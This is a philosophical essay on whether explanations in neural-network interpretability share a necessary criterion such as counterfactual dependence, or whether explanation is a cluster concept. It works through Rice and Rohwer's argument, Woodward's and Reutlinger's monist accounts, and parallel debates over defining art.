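# Do explanations in interpretability research share a necessary criterion, or is explanation a cluster concept?

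## What it means for explanations to share a criterion

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. One researcher traces a behaviour to a few internal parts of a network, another reports what change to the input would have reversed a decision, and a third points to a statistical pattern in the training data. All of them call the result an explanation. Philosophers of science have argued since the middle of the twentieth century over what an explanation is, including whether all explanations have some feature in common. Explanations of neural networks may likewise all have to pass some common test, or they may only resemble one another in overlapping ways.

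### Networks, interventions and what there is to explain

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure gradually adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only this procedure, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

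The network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into numbers and passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old. These intermediate numbers, called activations, vary with the input, while the parameters stay fixed after training. A component is any part of the network that a researcher singles out for study, such as a neuron (a unit that yields a single activation), a whole layer, or an attention head, which in a language model moves information from one position in the text to another. A component can also be a pattern spread across neurons, and many researchers study these patterns because single neurons often respond to several kinds of thing at once.

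All of this can be inspected exactly. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe it as a paradox that such complete knowledge of the lowest level does not readily lead to an understanding of the whole. Researchers therefore experiment, much as biologists do, mainly by intervening.

To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside, overriding its other causes. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs a language model on "the capital of Italy is" and records the activation of some component. The researcher then runs the model on "the capital of France is", but overwrites that component's activation with the Italian value. If the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the component has something to do with which country is in question. As they also note, the experiment cannot pick out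 information that both prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. An intervention that removes a component's contribution altogether, for example by setting its activation to zero, is called an ablation.

The philosopher James Woodward has given the standard definition, which Khalifa, Doble and Millson, in *Counterfactuals and Explanatory Pluralism*, set out in full. Suppose we want to know whether X affects Y. A proper intervention on X has to

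- cause X to take its new value;
- switch off the other causes of X;
- reach Y only by way of X;
- be statistically independent of any other cause of Y that bypasses X.

Their example of a failure is hot weather, which we can suppose raises both ice cream consumption and the murder rate. Heat affects the murder rate by a route other than ice cream, so it does not count as an intervention on ice cream consumption and gives no reason to think that eating ice cream causes murder. Overwriting an activation comes close to Woodward's ideal, because the researcher sets the value directly and lets the rest of the computation run. However, Sharkey and colleagues warn that such changes can push a network into states unlike any that occurred in training, where it may behave oddly.

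Researchers may want to explain a single output (such as a model's rejection of an application), a capability (such as arithmetic), or a tendency across many models. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives certain learning bounds as an example of explaining a tendency. These theorems relate the amount of training data to the expected errors on new data. The bounds are loose, but they help explain why networks often do better on unfamiliar cases after training on more examples. This explanation does not refer to any particular network or its components.

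Philosophers call what we want to explain the explanandum, and what does the explaining the explanans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, whose 1948 work shaped the modern debate, allowed the explanandum to be either a particular event (an oar looking bent in water on one occasion) or a general regularity (light following the law of refraction). In the capital cities example, the explanandum might be the output "Paris", and the explanans a claim about which component carries information about the country. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the two terms to neural networks and urges researchers to specify the behaviour and the range of inputs they mean to explain. This also helps when comparing explanations, since two that look like rivals may have different explananda.

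Explanations in interpretability research fall into four broad kinds. A mechanistic explanation identifies the internal components that produce a behaviour and describes how they work together. A causal explanation uses interventions to show which internal variables affect the output, and often also shows that these variables play the same roles as the steps of a simpler algorithm. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, usually the smallest one, that would have changed the output. A statistical explanation cites a pattern in the data or the activations that changes the probability of the outcome.

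The boundaries between the four kinds of explanation are blurry. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) characterizes its field by the search for components "causally responsible for specific behaviors", which makes mechanistic explanation a type of causal explanation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses interventions to define counterfactual questions, which concern how the output would have differed, given what actually happened, if a variable had taken another value. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". It is safest to treat the four labels as describing what an explanation mainly relies on, and a single piece of work can fit two of them.

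### Being an explanation and being a good one

A condition is necessary for a concept if everything that falls under the concept meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it falls under the concept. Having four sides is necessary for being a square but not sufficient, since other rectangles also have four sides. Being a square is sufficient for being a rectangle but not necessary. A necessary criterion of explanation is therefore a feature that every explanation must have.

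A criterion for being an explanation is different from a standard for good explanations. A long-winded explanation that only a specialist could follow may still be an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation valid for mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions: it concerns the network itself rather than the software around it, it refers to real entities rather than convenient fictions, it goes step by step from cause to effect, and it is falsifiable. In their view, which valid explanation is best depends partly on the concepts and purposes of the person who wants it.

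Their four conditions, however, define only a research field. They contrast step-by-step causal explanations with explanations by statistical relevance, by general law and by purpose (the heart is there to pump blood), but they call all of these explanations. So even if every mechanistic explanation met the four conditions, it would not follow that all explanations do. It is also unclear whether some familiar virtues, such as faithfulness to the model, are necessary for explaining the model at all or only measure how good an explanation is. They define faithfulness as a matter of degree.

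### Cluster concepts

An ordinary definition gives a single list of features that are each necessary and together sufficient. For example, a bachelor is an unmarried adult man.

A cluster concept also has a list, but it can do without any one item. Rice and Rohwer (2021), in *How to Reconcile a Unified Account of Explanation with Explanatory Diversity*, who argue that explanation is a concept of this sort, describe it as one for which several overlapping subsets of the listed features are sufficient while no single feature is necessary. The idea is easy to state formally. Let F be a finite set of features, and let S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ be subsets of F. A thing falls under the concept exactly when it has all the features in at least one of these subsets. No feature in F is necessary if the subsets have nothing in common:

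S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ = ∅

The smallest example has three features, F = {a, b, c}, and three sufficient subsets, {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Any two of the subsets share a feature, but no feature is in all three, so something can lack any one feature and still qualify. The concept still excludes anything with fewer than two of the features. If {a, b} and {b, c} were the only sufficient subsets, b would be necessary because it is in both.

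The members do have something in common, since each has at least two of the features a, b and c. But this only restates the rule for membership. It doesn't identify a further feature that explains why these combinations count and others don't.

A more serious complication is that the intersection is empty only relative to a list of features, and the list may be incomplete. Suppose everything with at least two of a, b and c also had a further feature d that nobody had listed. Then d would be necessary even though the subsets of F still had an empty intersection. So showing that explanations can lack any one of the features philosophers have proposed so far does not prove that explanations have no necessary feature. It does shift the burden of proof to anyone who claims that a feature like d exists.

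The idea goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, though his version was looser, with no fixed list of features and no combination of them that suffices. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asked readers to look at the things we call games (board games, card games, ball games, ring-a-ring-a-roses) and see whether they all have anything in common. Chess has a winner, for example, but ring-a-ring-a-roses doesn't. He found "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing", a phrase Rice and Rohwer quote, and compared these similarities to the resemblances in a family, where some members share a build and others an eye colour. Two members of such a family can also have nothing in common. If one member has features A to D, the next B to E, and so on, the fifth shares none with the first.

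Rice and Rohwer take the idea of family resemblance from Wittgenstein and accept that the boundaries of explanation may be vague. But they also want a principled way to separate explanations from non-explanations. Resemblance alone would not provide one, because almost anything resembles an explanation in some respect. Their account therefore has to rely on subsets of features that are sufficient for something to count as an explanation, since a candidate can be checked against a definite subset.

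### Pincock's dilemma

A difficulty for pluralism about explanation motivates this roundabout concept. Pluralism is the view that there are several kinds of explanation which no single analysis fits, while monism is the view that one analysis fits them all.

"Pluralism" also has a milder sense in interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) uses it for the view that scientific understanding often requires several cross-cutting models, each suited to a different aim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* denies that a network has a single correct explanation. A monist can agree with both, because one network might have many correct explanations that all meet the same criterion for being an explanation.

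The philosopher Christopher Pincock raises a difficulty for the stronger view. In a passage from 2018 that Rice and Rohwer quote, he asks pluralists to say "what all explanations have in common and what nevertheless divides these explanations". A common element might make all explanations a single kind, which would undermine pluralism. But if they have nothing in common, it is unclear why we should call them all explanations.

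Rice and Rohwer distinguish monists from philosophers who give up on a unified account of explanation. Monists such as Alexander Reutlinger think all explanations share counterfactual dependence, meaning that the outcome would have been different if the explaining factors had been different. Margaret Morrison, in the second group, doubts that explanation "is capable of being codified into a philosophical theory". The cluster view is meant to avoid this choice by unifying the concept through overlapping subsets of features, without requiring an element common to every case.

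The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because things that share a feature can still differ in kind. Bats and whales, for example, are both mammals but are different kinds of animal. A common feature rules out pluralism only if it fully accounts for why an explanation explains. Pincock himself thinks that all explanations cite some relation of dependence, and that different relations suit different questions.

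Whether all explanations share a feature is a separate question from whether that feature helps to distinguish explanations from things that do not explain. A discriminating criterion is a feature that belongs to every explanation and also helps to make this distinction.

Rice and Rohwer grant that all explanations share some features. Perhaps they all answer a why-question, contain some truth, or provide information about the world. But Rice and Rohwer regard such features as trivial. A field guide to birds contains plenty of truth and information, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it as an example of an account that is accurate but "merely descriptive". If containing some truth were the only thing all explanations shared, that would give monism little support.

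Harder cases more closely resemble real explanations. Khalifa and colleagues consider Moore's law, written as an equation that gives the number of transistors on a computer chip from the calendar year. The equation supports the counterfactual claim that if the year had been 1975, there would have been only one transistor per chip. But the date does not explain the number of transistors. It only correlates with whatever does. A requirement of counterfactual dependence that admits Moore's law may still be necessary for explanation, and may still exclude the bird guide, but it would then be only part of a definition.

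## The argument that explanation is a cluster concept

Rice and Rohwer collect seven accounts of scientific explanation from the literature, list the features that each one emphasizes, and argue that none of these features is necessary for an explanation. If several combinations of the features are also sufficient, explanation is a cluster concept.

### Seven lists of features

In a covering-law explanation, of the kind Hempel and Oppenheim described, we deduce what we want to explain from a general law and particular conditions. For example, this spoonful of salt dissolved because someone put it in water, and all salt dissolves in water. A causal explanation cites what brought the outcome about. For example, nine of the twelve native bird species on Guam died out because people accidentally introduced the brown tree snake, which had no natural predators there. A mechanistic explanation also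 describes how a system's parts are organized, such as how a bicycle's pedals drive the wheel through the chain.

A unificationist explanation brings very different phenomena under one pattern, as Darwin did with natural selection. An equilibrium explanation shows that a system tends towards a certain state and stays there. The biologist Ronald Fisher used one to explain why so many species have equal numbers of males and females. When one sex is rarer, its members have more opportunities to mate, so offspring of that sex have an advantage and the population moves back towards a 1:1 ratio.

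Mathematical explanations rely on mathematical facts, and statistical explanations rely on the statistical properties of a population. For example, Francis Galton used a statistical law to derive that if people's heights follow a bell curve in one generation, they will also follow one in the next.

The table gives the features that Rice and Rohwer list for each kind, and separates those on several lists from those on only one.

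| Kind of explanation | Features that are also on other lists | Features on this list only |
|---|---|---|
| Covering-law | Cites a law of nature; is true or accurate; makes the explanandum expected | Takes the form of an argument |
| Causal | Cites the relevant causes; is true or accurate; gives information about counterfactual dependence; describes a temporal order | None |
| Mechanistic | Cites the relevant causes; is true or accurate; gives information about counterfactual dependence; describes a temporal process | Cites the organization of the parts |
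| Unificationist | Cites laws or sufficiently invariant generalizations; is true or accurate | Connects disparate phenomena; is general |
| Equilibrium | Makes the explanandum expected; gives information about counterfactual dependence | Cites structural features of the whole system |
| Mathematical | Is true or accurate; gives information about counterfactual dependence | Cites mathematical facts |
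| Statistical | Cites statistical laws; gives information about counterfactual dependence | Cites statistical features of the population |

They don't think all seven lists suffice. The covering-law list fails because of cases like the flagpole. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics. This deduction has all four features on the list, but the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. They accept that the unificationist list may also be too weak. They give the other five as examples of lists that do suffice, although officially they assume only that some lists do.

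### Two rounds of elimination

In the first round they drop every feature in the right-hand column. They reason that if a feature is on only one list, explanations of other kinds can do without it. This removes seven features. In the second round they offer a counterexample to each of the remaining six.

Their counterexample to the claim that every explanation must cite causes comes from the philosopher Marc Lange. A mother cannot divide 23 strawberries evenly among her five children, because 23 is not a multiple of five. The explanation doesn't use the causal facts in the background, such as how she came to have 23 strawberries.

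The bridges of Königsberg are the counterexample to temporal order as a necessary criterion. The city had four areas of land joined by seven bridges, and nobody could find a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once. Each time walkers pass through an area, they use two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. So only the areas where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did. This explanation of why the walk is impossible doesn't describe any sequence of events.

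To show that explanations don't have to cite laws, proponents of the cluster view point to whole sciences instead of a single case. Biologists and social scientists often explain things without citing anything that qualifies as a law of nature. They do cite looser generalizations, and the argument leaves open whether explanations need those.

Rice and Rohwer also argue that an explanans need not make its explanandum expected. They say that we can explain a run of 100 heads by citing the propensity of a fair coin, even though the chance of such a run is about one in 10³⁰. This is the least convincing of their cases. The coin's fairness makes every sequence of 100 results equally likely, so it is unclear whether it explains why this one occurred. But more ordinary cases support the same point. For example, a careless throw explains a broken window even if most such throws miss.

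The last of these five counterexamples is to the claim that explanations must be true. Scientists often use idealizations, which are deliberate falsehoods, and Rice and Rohwer argue that some explanations cannot do without them. For example, physicists want to explain why very different fluids flow in similar large-scale patterns. One model they use, the lattice gas automaton, treats a fluid as a set of points that move and collide according to a simple rule, though no real fluid behaves this way. The full explanation also uses renormalization, a technique for showing which small-scale details make no difference at large scales. Renormalization requires the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of particles goes to infinity. Without this limit, the equations produce no phase transitions, such as boiling, because they give only smooth changes for any finite number of particles.

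Michael Strevens answers many cases of this sort by saying that an idealization is harmless when it distorts only factors that make no difference to the outcome, and Reutlinger adopts this answer. Rice and Rohwer reply that the thermodynamic limit is different, because it distorts features that physicists know to matter.

### The case of the two rocks

Counterfactual dependence is the remaining feature, and it is on all five of the lists that Rice and Rohwer treat as sufficient. We can check this by writing C for citing causes, O for temporal order, T for truth, L for laws, E for making the explanandum expected and D for counterfactual dependence:

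- causal: {C, O, T, D}
- mechanistic: {C, O, T, D, organization of parts}
- equilibrium: {E, D, structural features}
- mathematical: {T, D, mathematical facts}
- statistical: {L, D, statistical features}

The intersection of these sets is {D}, counterfactual dependence. So if the lists are right, five of the six counterexamples were unnecessary. For instance, the causal list does not include laws, so if it is sufficient, laws are not necessary. The same reasoning applies to causes, temporal order, expectation and truth. Only counterfactual dependence needs a counterexample from outside the lists, and that counterexample has to come from a single type of case.

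Julie throws a rock and breaks a classroom window. Michael throws one too, but his arrives just after hers. If Julie had not thrown her rock, Michael's would have broken the window, so the breaking does not counterfactually depend on her throw. Yet a teacher who wants to know whom to blame can explain the broken window by saying that Julie threw a rock at it. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause produces the effect before another can.

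A defender of counterfactual dependence might say that the real explanation is that someone threw a rock, since the window would have survived if no one had. Rice and Rohwer answer that this does not help the teacher, who needs to know which child broke the window. Woodward offers a different defence for a case in which the backup cause never occurs: if we hold its absence fixed, the effect depends on the first cause. But Michael did throw his rock, so holding the actual situation fixed does not help here.

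David Lewis suggested looking at when and how an effect occurs, as well as whether it occurs. Without Julie's throw, the window would have broken slightly later, and perhaps in a different pattern. Rice and Rohwer mention this proposal only in a note, but they have a general answer to it. Even if some related counterfactuals are true, it doesn't follow that the teacher has to cite them to explain. They draw on Khalifa and colleagues, who describe cases where counterfactual information is incidental to the explanation.

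A further difficulty is that the teacher's interest in blame, which makes "someone threw a rock" inadequate, also seems to change the explanandum. "Someone threw a rock" is a reasonable answer if she wants to know why the window is broken. If she wants to know why Julie is to blame and Michael isn't, that fact does depend on Julie's throw, because without it the blame would have fallen on Michael. The case works only if the explanandum is just that the window broke and Julie's throw is still the right thing to cite. Many people will think it is, since her rock did break the window, but the argument for an empty intersection rests on that judgement.

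If the judgement is correct, the teacher's explanation does not have all the features on any of the seven lists, because the causal list includes counterfactual dependence. Rice and Rohwer would then have to add a shorter list, presumably {C, O, T}. That list shares no features with the equilibrium list {E, D, structural features}, so the intersection of the lists would be empty.

### Truth and the features nobody listed

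Truth is missing from both the equilibrium list and the statistical list, and Rice and Rohwer don't say why. They later write that a statistical explanation is valuable partly because the features it cites "are true of the systems in which the explanandum occurs". The same surely goes for Fisher's explanation, which would not explain the sex ratio of a species in which the rarer sex had no advantage.

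If we add truth to both lists, all five lists share truth as well as counterfactual dependence. The example of the two rocks can then rule out only counterfactual dependence as a necessary criterion, since it is true that Julie threw a rock. To rule out truth, the argument would also need the example of the thermodynamic limit. That example supports a limited conclusion, since Rice and Rohwer say they deny only that an explanation must be completely true.

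A criterion for explanation could require less than complete truth but more than some truth. For example, it could require an explanation to be right about the factor it cites. A teacher who blames a child who threw nothing has not explained the broken window, even if she is right that a rock broke it. The thermodynamic limit also challenges this requirement, because the number of particles matters and physicists misdescribe it. But they use the false assumption to reach accurate conclusions about real fluids, and Rice and Rohwer agree that such explanations contain accurate information. Their counterexample therefore may not rule out a requirement to be accurate about what the outcome depends on.

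The omission of truth also casts doubt on the first round of elimination, which relies on the assumption that if a feature is not on a list, explanations of that kind can lack it. The philosophers who wrote about a kind of explanation may not have mentioned a feature because they took it for granted. Rice and Rohwer acknowledge that their survey is not exhaustive, but missing kinds of explanation would not weaken their argument, since adding an eighth kind could not add to the features that all the kinds share. Missing features are a more serious problem, since one of them might belong on every list. Rice and Rohwer think a closer look at the individual accounts is unlikely to reveal such a feature, but they do not argue the point at length.

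The result also depends on how finely we divide the features. "Organization of the parts" and "structural features of the whole system" count as two features, each on one list, but they could be counted as one feature on two lists. Pincock's proposal that all explanations cite some dependence relation is broader still. The example of the two rocks doesn't refute it, because the window's breaking depends causally on Julie's throw even if it doesn't depend on it counterfactually. Rice and Rohwer offer no counterexample to Pincock, but they object that his common feature is too thin because it leaves open which dependence relations explain and why scientists want to know about them.

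### What Rice and Rohwer deny

Rice and Rohwer dismiss trivial shared features, such as containing some truth, for a similar reason. They want an account of explanation to guide scientists and show why explanations are worth having, and they think such features do neither. They appeal to the philosopher Andrea Woody, who argues that explanations help a scientific community establish shared norms of reasoning. Knowing that explanations contain some truth would not tell us how they do this.

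Their claim is therefore that no shared feature can distinguish explanations from non-explanations, which is weaker than the claim that explanations share nothing. This could mean that no shared feature can make the distinction by itself. That is plausible, but a necessary criterion doesn't have to make the distinction by itself. It could also mean that no shared feature even helps to make the distinction. This second reading would exclude a necessary criterion that rules out some non-explanations, but calling a feature too thin to give a complete account of explanation does not establish it.

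Rice and Rohwer also consider the worry that a cluster concept would count too many things as explanations. They reply that the classic non-explanations, such as the flagpole and hexed salt, satisfy none of their sufficient lists. In the hexed salt example, a magician casts a spell on some salt, and we deduce that it will dissolve in water from the fact that all hexed salt does.

Rice and Rohwer do not go through the lists one by one, and the deduction of a flagpole's height from its shadow comes close to satisfying the mathematical list. The deduction uses trigonometry and its premises are true, so the remaining question is whether it provides information about counterfactual dependence. In one sense it does, since with the sun in the same place a shorter shadow would have meant a shorter pole. We can exclude this sense by defining dependence in terms of interventions, as Woodward does.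 If someone shortens the shadow by shining a lamp on part of it, the pole stays the same height. The hexed salt example fails more simply, because the salt would have dissolved without the spell. In both cases counterfactual dependence helps to exclude a non-explanation, as a discriminating criterion should. Rice and Rohwer can still say that an explanation can qualify by citing an actual cause instead, and that the explanation citing Julie's throw qualifies this way.

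Contrary to the cluster view, Eric Hochstein thinks that a good explanation of a complex phenomenon has to meet all the goals people associate with explanation, including describing mechanisms and enabling control, and that only a collection of models can do this. Rice and Rohwer object that scientists would then have explained far less than they claim, because for many phenomena nobody has a mechanistic model. In their view, a single model can explain a phenomenon on its own, and one phenomenon can have several explanations, none of which has to be the best.

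Defenders of the cluster view say it explains the state of the literature. If no feature is necessary, every proposed definition will have counterexamples, and philosophers who rely on different subsets of the features will keep disagreeing. This pattern is some evidence for the cluster view, but we would also expect a long run of failed definitions if the right one were just hard to find.

### The same dispute over art

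Philosophers of art have debated cluster concepts for longer. The best-known proposal is Berys Gaut's from 2000, which Longworth and Scarantino (2010) describe in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*. Gaut lists ten properties that help make something art, such as beauty, emotional expression, intellectual challenge and a high degree of skill. Having all ten is sufficient, and so are some smaller combinations. None of the ten is necessary, but a work of art must have at least one. For example, Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* arguably isn't beautiful, and ancient Egyptian art isn't intellectually challenging, but both count as art because of other properties on the list.

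Aaron Meskin found a loophole in Gaut's conditions. If we add "was made on a Thursday" to Gaut's ten properties, the new list still meets all the conditions, so being made on a Thursday would count towards being art. Longworth and Scarantino close the loophole by requiring each sufficient set to be minimal, meaning that it stops being sufficient if we remove any property.

The lists for explanation do not meet this requirement. The mechanistic list includes everything on the causal list, so if the causal list is sufficient, the organization of parts is not needed to make something an explanation. It only helps determine which kind of explanation it is. If Julie's throw explains the broken window, the causal list does not need counterfactual dependence either. The seven lists are better understood as descriptions of kinds of explanation than as a finished set of sufficient conditions.

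Another objection is that a cluster account is really a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* (2007) reports the criticism that such an account is equivalent to a long but finite disjunction. Satisfying the disjunction is then both necessary and sufficient. Gaut answered several of his critics in *The Cluster Account of Art Defended* (2005), where he maintained that art cannot be defined. Longworth and Scarantino accept the point and call their own account a definition, but say that it differs from a classical one because no single list of features is both necessary and sufficient.

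This matters more for explanation than the quarrel over the word "definition" would suggest. Longworth and Scarantino also drop the condition that no feature is necessary, since the same property might turn up in every disjunct. Suppose that the case of the two rocks fails. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and S for structural features, the disjunction for explanation would begin

(C ∧ O ∧ T ∧ D) ∨ (E ∧ S ∧ D) ∨ …

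and because D is in every disjunct, we can take it outside the brackets:

D ∧ [(C ∧ O ∧ T) ∨ (E ∧ S) ∨ …]

An explanation would then need counterfactual dependence together with one of several further sets of features. This would not be a cluster concept in Rice and Rohwer's sense, but it would keep the different kinds of explanation and their overlapping features. Similarly, Mag Uidhir and Magnus (2011), in *Art Concept Pluralism*, object to the cluster account of art that art must at least be the product of intentional action. Gaut, who defends the cluster account, himself treats being the product of an action as necessary.

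Adajian (2012), in *Defining Art*, holds that a list explains little without a principle for what belongs on it and how to extend it to new cases. Rice and Rohwer want philosophers to add features as they identify new kinds of explanation. But to do that, philosophers must already have some way of telling that something is an explanation. This is a practical problem for interpretability, a young field whose results philosophers were not considering when they developed the seven accounts.

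Gaut's answer, as Fokt (2014) reports in *The Cluster Account of Art*, is that we find the sufficient combinations by inspection, considering whether something that has a given combination would be art. Fokt points out that ten properties give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to inspect. The thirteen features of explanation would give 8,192. The number is not a serious objection by itself, because nobody needs to check every combination to use the concept.

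Fokt's other worry is harder to answer. People apply different standards to art from different periods. Duccio's *Maestà*, a fourteenth-century altarpiece, counts as highly original for changes that would hardly register in a modern work. If the criteria vary in this way, he argues, what makes something art may in the end be a social practice. Rice and Rohwer face a version of this problem, since they say that explanations are valuable "because scientists find them valuable". They also want their account to guide scientists, which it can do only if a scientific community can be wrong about what explains.

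A related objection is that the features don't have fixed weights that we can add up, since people who disagree about whether something is art often cite a feature in order to argue that it ought to count. A cluster theorist can reply that the account never needed weights, and Gaut himself doubts that anyone could assign them reliably. But the account does need facts about which combinations of features suffice, and the two sides in a dispute may disagree about exactly those facts. Longworth and Scarantino allow that it is indeterminate whether some borderline combinations suffice, which is reasonable as long as there are also plenty of clear cases.

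Mag Uidhir and Magnus go further and argue that a cluster account is not pluralist enough, because it still describes a single concept, however complicated. They compare art with species. Biologists use different concepts of species for different purposes, based on observable characteristics, interbreeding or common descent. Hazelwood (2021), in *Practice-centered pluralism and a disjunctive theory of art*, accepts the comparison and combines several theories of art into one disjunctive definition. Magnus and Mag Uidhir, in *Art concept pluralism undermines the definitional project*, reply that pluralism is no basis for such a definition.

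If explanation were like this, "mechanistic explanation" and "statistical explanation" would involve different concepts, and there would be no general concept for a cluster account to describe. But Kwong, in *Pluralism, Eliminativism, and the Definition of Art*, objects that such pluralists cannot say what makes a given concept a concept of art, which is Pincock's dilemma again. Magnus and Mag Uidhir (2024), in *Does Art Pluralism Lead to Eliminativism?*, concede much of this. They say we can keep the word "art" for loose conversation but should not expect talk of art in general to be of any use in theorizing.

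## The rival view that every explanation shows what the outcome depends on

Counterfactual dependence is the most popular candidate for a criterion that all explanations share. Counterfactual monists think all explanations work by showing this dependence, whether they cite causes or mathematical facts.

### What if things had been different?

The view grew out of Woodward's (2003) theory of causal explanation. He holds that an explanation must help us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. Roski (2020), in *Metaphysical explanations and the counterfactual theory of explanation*, gives the example of a car travelling at 80 miles per hour. We can explain its speed by citing the force on the gas pedal, the workings of the car and the laws of mechanics. The same information lets us calculate how fast the car would have gone if the driver had pressed harder or more gently.

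Woodward's four conditions on an intervention ensure that we attribute such a pattern to the right factor. Suppose engineers fit a clamp to the pedal to test whether the pedal's position affects the speed. The clamp must set the position in place of the driver's foot, and it must not also release the handbrake. The engineers must not press the pedal hardest on downhill stretches, because the slope affects the speed independently of the pedal. If the speed still changes when all four conditions hold, the pedal's position is a cause of the speed.

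Woodward did not offer this as a theory of all explanations. He accepts that some are not causal, and Roski notes that he even suggested we can recognize these because their counterfactuals don't describe interventions. For example, nobody can intervene to make 23 a multiple of five. Monists keep his idea that explanations answer what-if questions, but many drop the requirement that the answers describe interventions.

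### Reutlinger's three conditions

The most precise version of the view comes from Reutlinger (2016), in *Is There A Monist Theory of Causal and Noncausal Explanations?* He divides the explanans into generalizations G₁, …, Gₘ and statements S₁, …, Sₙ about particular conditions. They explain the explanandum E if and only if they meet three conditions:

- Truth: the generalizations, the statements and E are all at least approximately true.
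- Implication: the generalizations and statements together entail E, or entail a probability of E given the statements. This probability can be low.
- Dependency: the generalizations support at least one counterfactual saying that if the particular conditions had been different, in some way the generalizations allow, E or its probability would have been different too.

One of Reutlinger's test cases is why no one could walk through Königsberg crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once. The generalization is Euler's theorem that such a walk is possible only if at most two areas of land have an odd number of bridges, and the particular condition is that all four areas in Königsberg did. From these we can also work out what would have made the walk possible. With any one bridge missing, only two areas would have had an odd number, and the walk could have started in one and ended in the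 other.

### Why meeting the conditions is not enough

Khalifa and colleagues use Moore's law to show that these conditions are too weak. They write the law as

N = 2^((year − 1975)/1.5)

where N is the number of transistors per chip. This gives 2⁸ = 256 transistors for 1987 and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for 1990. Read literally, the equation is badly wrong, because chips already had thousands of transistors in 1975. But we can multiply the right-hand side by the correct starting number, and the objection is unaffected. The law then meets all three conditions, yet citing the date gives us only a pseudo-explanation, something that has the form of an explanation but does not explain.

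A monist might reply that Moore's law is the wrong sort of generalization. Reutlinger requires the generalizations to be true non-accidentally, and a trend that chip makers kept up for some decades may not qualify. However, this requirement does not exclude Roski's example of the set whose only member is Mars. Necessarily, the set exists if and only if Mars does. The existence of either follows from the existence of the other, and neither would exist without the other. So Reutlinger's conditions allow us to explain the set's existence by citing Mars's existence, which many philosophers accept, but they also allow us to explain Mars's existence by citing the set's, which is absurd.

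The conditions also admit irrelevant material. A good explanation still meets all three if we add "everything is identical to itself" to it. Roski points out that requiring every part of the explanans to be necessary for deriving the explanandum would exclude too much. For example, "snow is white and grass is green" follows from its two halves without any generalization, so citing the two halves would no longer count as explaining it.

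### Parts and wholes

Woodward's conditions on interventions exclude Moore's law, because changing the year changes the number of transistors only through other things that happen as time passes, such as improvements in manufacturing. Khalifa and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter monism on their opponents' behalf, which they call quasi-interventionism. It keeps Woodward's conditions, except that the explaining factor need only depend counterfactually on the intervention, whether or not the intervention causes it.

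But this version excludes explanations of a whole by its parts. For example, we might explain a group's ability to solve problems by its members' intelligence and their norms for working together. Removing the smartest member changes the membership, but it also directly changes the group whose ability we want to explain. Woodward requires an intervention to affect the outcome only through the explaining factor, so this removal does not qualify. If we drop this requirement, hot weather will again count as an intervention on ice cream consumption, and eating ice cream will seem to explain murder.

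Some mechanistic explanations of neural networks raise the same problem. When a researcher ablates a component to explain a network's ability to do arithmetic, they change the network that has the ability. Woodward's conditions can hold when a researcher overwrites an activation to explain a single output, because the activation comes earlier in the computation than the output.

A monist could relax the requirement only for the relation between parts and their whole. The hot weather example would still fail the requirement, because ice cream consumption is not part of the murder rate. Khalifa and colleagues would probably call this pluralism, since they say the same of proposals that hold causal explanations to criteria other explanations can ignore. But one condition with a stated exception may not amount to two different analyses of explanation.

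In *Quasi-Interventionism*, the same three critics, Millson, Khalifa and Doble, prefer the stricter version to other forms of monism because it gives stronger necessary conditions, although they still deny that the conditions are sufficient. This suggests a more modest monism, on which every explanation meets certain conditions but some pseudo-explanations meet them too. Khalifa and colleagues concede that a view of this kind, based on Reutlinger's three conditions, "may well be true".

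### Holding the backup fixed

Cases with a backup cause, such as Rice and Rohwer's two rocks, threaten even the modest view. Suppose a hospital has a generator that starts whenever the mains fail. The lights are on because of the mains, but they would have been on anyway. Write L = 1 if the lights are on, M = 1 if the mains are working and G = 1 if the generator is running. Then

L = M ∨ G and G = ¬M

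so L is 1 whatever happens to M. Woodward's reply is to hold the backup fixed. The generator is in fact off, and if we keep it off by setting G = 0, the first equation reduces to L = M. The lights now depend on the mains.

The same method may work for the two rocks if we hold fixed the fact that Michael's rock never struck the intact window, even though he threw it. Without Julie's throw, the window would then have survived. It is strange to imagine a rock heading for an intact window and somehow not hitting it, but no stranger than what happens in many experiments. For example, researchers who ablate one part of a language model sometimes have to disable another part that would compensate for it.

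Sometimes both causes operate at once, as when two rocks hit a window together. Here we have to change one cause rather than hold it fixed. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock permit this within what they call a redundancy range, the values that cause could have had without altering the outcome. Either rock alone would have broken the window, so we may suppose that one was never thrown, and whether the window breaks then depends on the other.

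Andreas and Günther propose a rival theory in *Actual Causation*. On their theory, one event causes another only if some partial description of the situation leaves open whether the effect occurs, but implies that it occurs if the cause does. They claim to capture more cases than any theory that tests for dependence while holding other things fixed. If they are right, we can identify a cause without asking what would have happened in its absence.

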